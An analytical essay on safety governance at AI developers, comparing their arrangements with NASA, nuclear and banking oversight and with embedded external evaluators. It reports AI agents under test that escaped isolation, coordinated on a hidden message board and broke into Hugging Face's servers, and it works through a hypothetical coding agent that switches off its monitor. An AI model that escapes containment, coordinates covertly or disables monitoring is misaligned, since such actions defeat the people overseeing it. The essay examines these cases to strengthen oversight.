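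Whichever account is right, specialists are now responsible for separate dangers, and Jain has to see how those dangers combine. If a model could use hacking to steal information about a pathogen, the cybersecurity and biology specialists might each leave the risk to the other. The reorganization came while experienced people were leaving. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

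### A warning in May

The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their isolated computers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible, so the power to refuse a launch would not have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the failure to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. The leaders who handled an outage on July 5 did not know about the message board. Their staff closed some security holes and rebuilt the affected system, accidentally erasing the board, and the tests resumed. The agents had a new board by July 8 and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by July 11.

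The team that saw the first signs may have assumed that security would deal with them, through diffusion of responsibility. Or it may have reported them to people who did nothing, as happened to Rodney Rocha at NASA. OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings, which fits either explanation. Merging safety with research might help those two groups share such warnings, but this one also needed to reach the people handling security.

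OpenAI already had automated monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They covered many training runs but not these tests. The company thinks its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Some of the remedies support Chen's case for integration. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among them. The company is now training models to recognize a broken or impossible task and stop safely. Even if a separate safety office had recommended this, the people who run the training would have had to make the change.

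OpenAI also paused some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, as the Aerospace Corporation does. It also gives responders a kind of stop authority long before a release. But OpenAI adopted the rule just after an accident, and NASA also tended to be careful just after accidents.

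### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model releases, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces parts of Robinson's essay. Robinson wanted AI developers to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of protection and slow, careful planning. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had never met a colleague who had experience keeping airplanes or reactors safe. He considered staying to fight for changes, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to think about such changes.

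Robinson also called his former colleagues smart, hardworking people who "try to make good choices" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He complained about the same kind of schedule pressure that worried the Columbia board, not about colleagues leaving safety to somebody else. That pressure seems to have affected the safety staff as much as anyone. He thought stronger incentives from outside the company were a big part of the answer.

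OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. That same week, it shelved the launch of a version of its Astra model that had failed its safety tests. This shows that failing safety tests could stop a launch three months after the merger, but not that it would have done so before Hugging Face or will in two years.

The day before the essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers, who the company said had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team and left OpenAI in July, said that people needed to know what kind of information it was. The dispute shows why it matters who can dismiss safety staff. Even the protection that the British banking commission proposed for chief risk officers would not have covered ordinary researchers.

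### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gives safety authority to a named person. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The officer's approval covered some training decisions as well as release. The board learned of the decisions, and employees could report violations of the policy anonymously.

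In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan understood the models and had the standing to disagree with the chief executive. But a chief science officer helps create the models that the Responsible Scaling Officer has to judge. NASA had a similar problem at the Johnson Space Center, where one official had to review his own work.

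Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and loosened its commitment to hold back a model if the safeguards weren't ready. A company can give its safety officer power and then change the rules the officer enforces. The director of Naval Reactors is better protected from such changes because his position rests on a law.

Anthropic has argued since 2023 that safety researchers need to work with the most capable models, because some problems don't appear in smaller ones. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for flaws in colleagues' safety methods. In 2025 the team published its own review of a company report on whether a Claude model might sabotage people's work. The team's members are working researchers who check other researchers. This is close to the third position on safety authority, except that they advise and cannot refuse a waiver.

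Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, relies more on committees. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, led in 2025 by the chief operating officer and the head of responsibility, reviews projects and advises the teams that build models. Another council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends ways to reduce the risks of very powerful AI. The laboratory's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework requires an "appropriate" governance body to accept the safety case for a dangerous model before release, but does not name the body's members.

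In 2024 the laboratory's safety researchers said that those studying long-term dangers sat alongside those doing safety training for Gemini, Google's main family of models. For release decisions, Google has a separate group test each model. The group tells the developers its general findings but keeps the test questions secret, so the developers cannot train the model to pass. This is a sensible precaution, and it makes the testing more independent than most of the second nurses' checks in the study of hospital double-checks.

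The arrangement was hard to judge from outside, though. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first safety document for the model about three weeks later. Google said that the model was experimental and that the company had done the safety tests.

| | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for safety work | The company | The company | The company |
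| Where safety researchers work | Under the head of research and safety | Alongside model research | In a safety organization that also works on Gemini |
| Who advises on a release | Safety Advisory Group | Safety researchers, including an internal review team | Responsibility and Safety Council |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance body that Google does not name |
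| Who sets the safety requirements | The company's leaders | The company's leaders and board | The company |

At all three companies, the people who decide on a release also answer for the company's results or report to people who do. None has anything like SUBSAFE's technical authority, though OpenAI's board committee and Anthropic's officer come closest in their power to refuse a release.

### Microsoft and Meta spread the work out

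Microsoft's central Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to products. It had about 30 people in 2020. According to a March 2023 report by Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton, Microsoft moved most of them to other teams in October 2022 and laid off the last seven the following spring.

John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, explained the 2022 change to the team in a meeting that Schiffer and Newton heard on a recording. He said that the work would shift to the teams building the products, and that there was very strong pressure from the top to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. His explanation supports reading the change either as a plan to give engineers more ownership or as the removal of an obstacle under schedule pressure.

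Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI to write rules for all its teams. In May 2023 the company said nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, more than a third of them full-time, so the work continued after the seven layoffs. But former members of Ethics and Society said product teams had often not known how to apply the general principles, and that showing them had been the team's job.

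Company-wide rules also did not stop one early test. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that reviewed major releases and could reject them. In 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without asking for the board's approval, and Microsoft eventually confirmed it.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members went to teams building generative AI, and others went to computing infrastructure. Meta said that this brought them closer to the technology. Former staff told Business Insider that the old team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before anyone adopted its ideas.

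In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its reviews of privacy and social risks. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system. Meta said people would still review new and complicated problems. Zvika Krieger, who had led an earlier responsible innovation team there, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta mostly judges them on other things.

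Krieger's point is a serious problem for the case for embedding. An AI developer that disbands a central team does not automatically get the long training and freedom from deadline bonuses that Naval Reactors' engineers had. But Meta's old team was central and separate, and its former members say it spent much of its time losing arguments.

### What people inside the companies told researchers

Before most of these reorganizations, three groups of researchers interviewed people who worked on AI or its ethics. The interviews are now mainly of historical interest because they took place before AI agents could work for days and before most of the rules about releases existed.

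For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organizations. Most said that responsible AI work began only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Often nobody was accountable for the work, and employees who did it got little credit in their performance reviews. Leaving responsibility with everyone had produced little ownership in these organizations, because addressing harm was effectively voluntary.

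Central ethics staff had problems too. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) reports interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Their employers had announced ethical principles but gave ethics staff little authority, so they had to persuade product teams one at a time. Product launches took priority over ethics work, whose benefits were hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships staff relied on. Staff who pressed an objection took a personal risk, which members of minority groups felt most.

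Ali and colleagues' finding about reorganizations applies to any company that keeps moving its safety staff, whichever way it moves them. A safety researcher who has persuaded a model builder to take a certain test seriously may have to start again with someone new a few months later. Embedding safety staff could protect such relationships if the company then left them in place.

David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, asked 27 AI engineers about questions from responsible AI guidelines. The engineers often thought the questions were not theirs to answer. Modern software combines parts built by many people, so an engineer who made one part could say the danger depended on whoever used it next, and another could blame whoever had supplied the data. Some of the remaining work fell to low-status staff.

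This looks very much like diffusion of responsibility, but dividing the product into parts was enough to cause it, even without a safety department. The same was true of the teams of AI coders that did worse than a single agent. Removing a separate safety team will not restore ownership if engineers still believe that the next person will deal with the problem.

All three studies relied on people's accounts of their own work, and people who agree to talk about ethics may be more frustrated or more interested than their colleagues. None of the studies compared similar teams with and without a separate checker.

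More recent assessments don't measure engineers' ownership of safety either. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded the main developers in 2025 using their published policies, test results and answers to a survey. Its grades can reflect whether a company has a policy for reporting concerns, but they don't show how often engineers find and fix flaws in their own models.

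Nobody appears to have published a measurement of engineers' ownership of safety at an AI developer before and after a reorganization. Companies' statements about integration and departing staff's complaints are no substitute for one. Leike and Robinson complained about resources, priorities and speed, and safety staff are not the people most likely to notice if their presence has made others careless.

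OpenAI may have some of the necessary records. It could count how many problems the people managing a training run reported before a monitor or a safety researcher found them, and compare the months before and after July 2026. But the Hugging Face break-in happened that month, and OpenAI then expanded its monitoring and told everyone to take warnings more seriously. A rise in reports could come from any of these changes.

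## Whether AI developers should have an independent safety authority

Nobody has measured how engineers at AI developers respond to a separate safety team, so people who propose new arrangements argue mostly from other industries. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes the proposal closest to the Columbia board's. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalization of deviance" in her study of the Challenger accident to describe how people who repeatedly depart from a safety rule without disaster come to see the departure as normal.

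Barkett and colleagues compared the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX accidents and found pressure to deliver, false comfort from past success, warnings that never reached anyone who could act on them, and overseers who had grown too close to the people they oversaw. They think AI developers now have all of these problems.

### An authority insulated from release dates

Barkett and colleagues want safety organizations to have a reporting line insulated from deployment timelines. These organizations could delay or halt a release, and managers under pressure to ship could not override them. Someone would have to answer each safety objection in writing, and unresolved objections would go up a separate chain of command. The developer would also need positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release, much as the Aerospace Corporation requires it before a launch.

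The evidence that AI developers should have an independent safety authority is limited. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters to study, and they acknowledge that these cases can show how organizations drift but not how often drift ends in failure. They don't discuss whether the people who build models would become less careful once somebody else could halt a release. Boeing moved its engineers into a separate chain of command in 2019, but the pressure on its safety staff continued.

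One way to test whether a company is drifting or learning is to look at what prompts it to change its safety policy. A learning company would revise the policy when it discovers something about safety, while a drifting one would loosen it in response to competitors. OpenAI's provision for relaxing its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model looks like drift, while its stricter rules on alerts after the Hugging Face break-in look like learning. Researchers would need to classify many more revisions to tell which pattern is stronger.

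### Auditors and the European code

Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, proposed in 2022 that AI developers adopt the three lines of defence that banks use, with research and product teams as the first line. He thought this would expose risks that nobody was covering, but acknowledged there was little evidence on how well the approach works.

In a later paper, Schuett argued for the third line, internal audit. A board learns about risk mostly from the executives it is supposed to supervise, so it needs someone independent of them to tell it whether the company's safety process works. Auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. He warned that auditors would add friction, that senior managers might capture them, and that their usefulness would depend on their ability to recognize a bad process.

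An auditor of this kind seems unlikely to dilute ownership much. Knowing that somebody will examine the company's procedures next spring gives a researcher little reason to skip a test today. But the auditors at HBOS left it to others to judge whether loans were sound, and an auditor who can't tell a good safety test from a bad one would also have to leave that judgment to others.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, follows a similar scheme. Companies that sign it agree to define who oversees severe risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who gives assurance that it is adequate. They divide these duties among the board, executives, operational teams and, where they exist, internal and external auditors. They must also give the people with these duties enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code calls the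 managers' share "ownership", but this means accountability for a risk.

Under the code, companies can largely choose among the three positions. A developer could comply with or without a separate safety department, as long as it had assigned the duties sensibly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or they can't find any evaluators after a reasonable effort.

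All this could leave one researcher sharing responsibility for safety with four or five groups. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from several disasters and caution that overlapping responsibilities bring their own coordination risks. They still favor some overlap because it allows independent checks. They write that organizations with good safety records spread responsibility for safety widely but make clear who is accountable for each decision.

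The gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in shows why it matters who is responsible for a safety check. If researchers, security staff, risk staff and an auditor all share the duty to check a monitor's coverage, each can assume that another has done it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Nancy Leveson's methods to AI. This approach would start with a constraint, such as "no agent under test can reach the internet", and then assign the job of enforcing it. A company could name one person to enforce that rule and another to try to break it.

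Kroll and colleagues are also skeptical of official critics. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate has little effect if the rest of the team sees the dissent as a formality. A critic without independence, information, protection or influence can make a decision look well examined without changing it.

### Outside evaluators with desks inside

In late 2026 two AI developers tried another kind of separation by bringing in evaluators who work on the companies' premises but for a different employer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised this in September and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

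In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR had previously relied much more on what Anthropic chose to send. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about a February 2026 report, drew on evidence including five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could also veto some of METR's reviews, including Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though it made no redactions to that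 one. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's reports.

OpenAI announced its program in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three other organizations. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers, Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them.

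| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would | Its risk assessments, with any redactions Anthropic requires |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
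| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, which can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests, for six weeks | Findings on released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Some lessons, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

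Neither company has announced that any of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release. The evaluators can report their findings to the company and, within limits, to the public. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's full findings will also go to the safety committee of OpenAI's board, which can delay a release.

Publishing can still matter. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A second opinion is valuable here because a developer that is the only judge of whether it has reached its own threshold can postpone the consequences without formally waiving them.

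OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce, which is taking no payment from the company, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

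Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators but thought the program fell short of Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. Woods advised safety organizations to bring help as well as objections, and for the same reason, researchers may well get more immediate use from Goodfire than from a critical report.

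By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had reduced the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterization. Apollo had the right to complain because its agreement lets it explain the limits of its work, whereas an employee whose access was cut in the same way might have had to resign before she could say so publicly.

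Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR is also socially close to the companies and has shared a research center with some of their staff. A bank can't ask its regulator to leave, so Gyges has a point about power, but that point bears less on whether METR's findings are accurate.

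Dobbe lists four things, taken from Leveson, that a controller needs to control a dangerous process: a goal, the ability to observe the process, a good model of how it works, and the ability to act on it. Embedded evaluators have the goal and the expertise, and varying access to observe, but they can act only by persuading someone. A headquarters department with a veto but no access to training runs would be able to act on the process but not observe it.

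### What changes when the product is a model

The Columbia board wrote its recommendations for NASA, which had thousands of written requirements. AI developers differ from NASA in several ways that affect the choice among the three positions.

AI developers have few settled safety requirements, whereas civilian nuclear regulators have numerical limits to enforce. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites the rule that a reactor design must keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. It suggests that AI developers might similarly have to show that the chance of a model escaping human control is below 1 in 100,000, but offers this number only as an illustration.

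Nobody knows how to show that a model meets such a limit, so an office whose main power was to refuse waivers would rarely get to use it. This weakens the case for the Columbia board's version of independence and favors giving the decision to people who can judge an unfamiliar danger, whether they work inside or outside the line organization. But a company that writes its own first requirements can make them easy to meet, which is a reason to involve outsiders in writing them even where they couldn't yet enforce them.

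An inspector with a good gauge can measure a valve without knowing how to design one, but safety tests for AI are less dependable. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether models might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught them to do well on the tests.

This difference most supports the third position, because an active researcher is the most likely to notice that a test has stopped working. It weakens the case for a department of auditors with checklists. It is also a problem for line ownership, because outsiders find it hard to challenge a judgment that isn't based on an agreed measurement. It therefore matters more that the person making the judgment is independent than it would if they were assessing a valve.

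Developers shape a model's behavior while they train it, and they may use it internally for months before releasing it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier.

The case for line ownership is strong here, because the people who choose the training exercises can remove a hazard before anyone else sees it. The same reason supports Leveson's advice to put safety engineers beside the designers. A department that can only veto releases would act too late to prevent some of the worst accidents. An independent authority would also need power over training and internal use, where a halt might cost more and happen more often.

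NASA and the Navy reformed after they lost crews, and investigators could work out roughly what had gone wrong. But Barkett and colleagues fear that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from, or too hard to understand for anyone to learn the right lesson.

This helps the Columbia board's side most. If line managers will eventually give in to a deadline, a company may not be able to wait for an accident to prove it. But the company might also discover too late that its safety authority was ineffective. Developers will have to learn mostly from smaller failures. They have an advantage over NASA here, because they can run a model thousands of times in a simulated office and see what it does, and NASA could not repeat a shuttle launch that often.

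### One model, three designs

Suppose a developer plans to release a coding agent in three weeks. The company's rule allows the agent to switch off the software that monitors it in at most 1 of every 1,000 test runs. Testers run it 2,000 times, and it switches off the monitor six times. If the true rate were at the limit, six or more failures would occur in only about 1 of every 60 batches of 2,000 runs, so the agent's true rate is probably above the limit.

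The cause is a training exercise that rewarded the agent for finishing its task even when the monitor was off, but nobody knows this yet. Retraining would take a month, while a filter that blocks the commands the agent used would take two days.

#### A separate department

A safety department with its own budget refuses to approve a finished agent. The research team adds a filter, runs the tests again and finds no failures in 2,000 runs. The department then approves the release.

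Even an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would complete 2,000 runs without a failure about 14 percent of the time. More seriously, the agent still has the habit it learned in training and may find a command the filter doesn't block. The department stopped an unsafe release, but accepted a superficial repair because it didn't know enough about the training to ask for a better one.

Ownership may have been diluted months earlier, if a researcher saw the agent switch off a monitor in the spring and left the problem for the safety department's tests. Pressure could also weaken the rule itself, if the chief executive tires of delays and raises the limit to 5 in 1,000. Risk staff can weaken a safeguard too. According to Kroll and colleagues, an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates threatened the bank's bonds, and the risk department responded by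 changing the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

#### Line ownership

If the head of research is responsible for the agent's safety and there is no separate safety department, this arrangement can prevent the problem when it works well. The researcher who sees the odd run in the spring knows that nobody will check after her, so she spends an afternoon tracing it to the training exercise and removing that exercise.

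If she is too busy, the six failures appear three weeks before a release date that the head of research has already promised. He can call them a fluke, order another 2,000 runs and report the better batch. He may sincerely believe he is being thorough. The deadline puts pressure on his decision about how much evidence is enough, and nobody outside the team has to find out there were two batches.

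Engineers' ownership of safety can be diluted at AI developers too. If eight teams each contribute training exercises, each may assume that another team is checking how the exercises work together. The AI coders who divided up the sepsis program had a similar problem, though they had no safety department.

#### Independent engineers with stop authority

In the third design, a senior engineer from a separate safety group has worked alongside the researchers since training began. Her group pays her and provides her computing power, and she can stop a training run as well as a release. She knows the exercises, so she suspects the right one and confirms her suspicion with a small experiment. She refuses to accept the filter as the only fix.

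She lets the company release a version that can suggest code but can't run commands while the researchers retrain the full agent. She then asks for 3,000 runs without a failure, on tests the researchers have never seen. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass all 3,000 only about 5 percent of the time.

The researchers may come to rely on the safety engineer and stop looking into odd runs themselves. She can discourage this by recording what they missed, as Naval Reactors does with its shipyards. She could also face pressure, though gentler than the pressure on the head of research, because the researchers are her friends and she may want a job with them in two years. If she helped design a repair, another engineer should decide whether it works.

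This example favors the third design because the cause lay in the training and the engineer happened to know about it. If the danger had been obvious and the repair only expensive, the separate department would have done just as well, and the company could have kept her building models. Without such an engineer, the company would have to choose between the department's superficial repair and the head of research's second batch.

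### What a developer could measure

A developer could find out which of these problems it has. The most direct measure of ownership is the share of hazards that the builders find. But simply comparing their count with the reviewers' is misleading, because reviewers may never see problems that builders fixed early.

A better method is capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the builders list 60 hazards in a model. Reviewers search the same version without seeing that list and find 30, including 20 that the builders had listed. Since the builders caught two-thirds of the reviewers' hazards, they probably caught about two-thirds of all hazards, which implies a total of about 90. The two lists contain 70 different hazards, so about 20 remain undiscovered.

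The estimate will be too optimistic if both groups mainly notice the obvious hazards, but it is still useful for comparisons over time. If the builders' share fell from two-thirds to half after the company created a safety authority, and the models had not become much harder to check, that would be good evidence of dilution.

The company could also run an experiment in which it reviews every major change to its training but tells only a random half of the teams in advance. If the teams expecting a review found a smaller share of their own hazards, the expectation would be the likely reason. The company would need plenty of data, because with 200 known hazards in each half, a drop from 67 to 57 percent would barely stand out from chance. The surprise would also wear off once teams learned that the company reviewed everyone.

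To detect schedule pressure, the company could log each safety objection and, if it was overruled, who overruled it and why, then compare the share overruled at different points in the schedule. If managers overrule one objection in ten during ordinary weeks and four in ten just before a release, the release date is probably affecting their judgment, unless the late objections are weaker. The board should also worry if the log contains no objections at all.

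Kroll and colleagues describe a practice at large internet companies that makes such overruling easier to see. Engineers and executives agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, and the company delays new features if the service exceeds that limit. Executives can usually override the limit, but they give something up by doing so, and a written review follows. An AI developer could agree on its limit for switched-off monitors before anyone had seen the results, and count how often executives override it.

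A company should measure the time a release spends waiting for reviewers separately from the time they spend testing it. If approval takes ten days because reviewers spend eight on other requests and two testing the model, the company should hire more reviewers or review fewer things rather than cut the testing. It should also record how many reviews changed the model or the decision.

Managers who know that the company counts hazards and objections will be tempted to improve the counts. A team could split one hazard into five, or persuade a colleague to withdraw an objection before anyone logs it. Wasil and colleagues point to the nuclear industry, where visiting experts assess a plant's safety culture by watching people work, interviewing staff and examining past decisions. Embedded evaluators could do the same at an AI developer, but they would need to talk to employees the company had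 not chosen for them.
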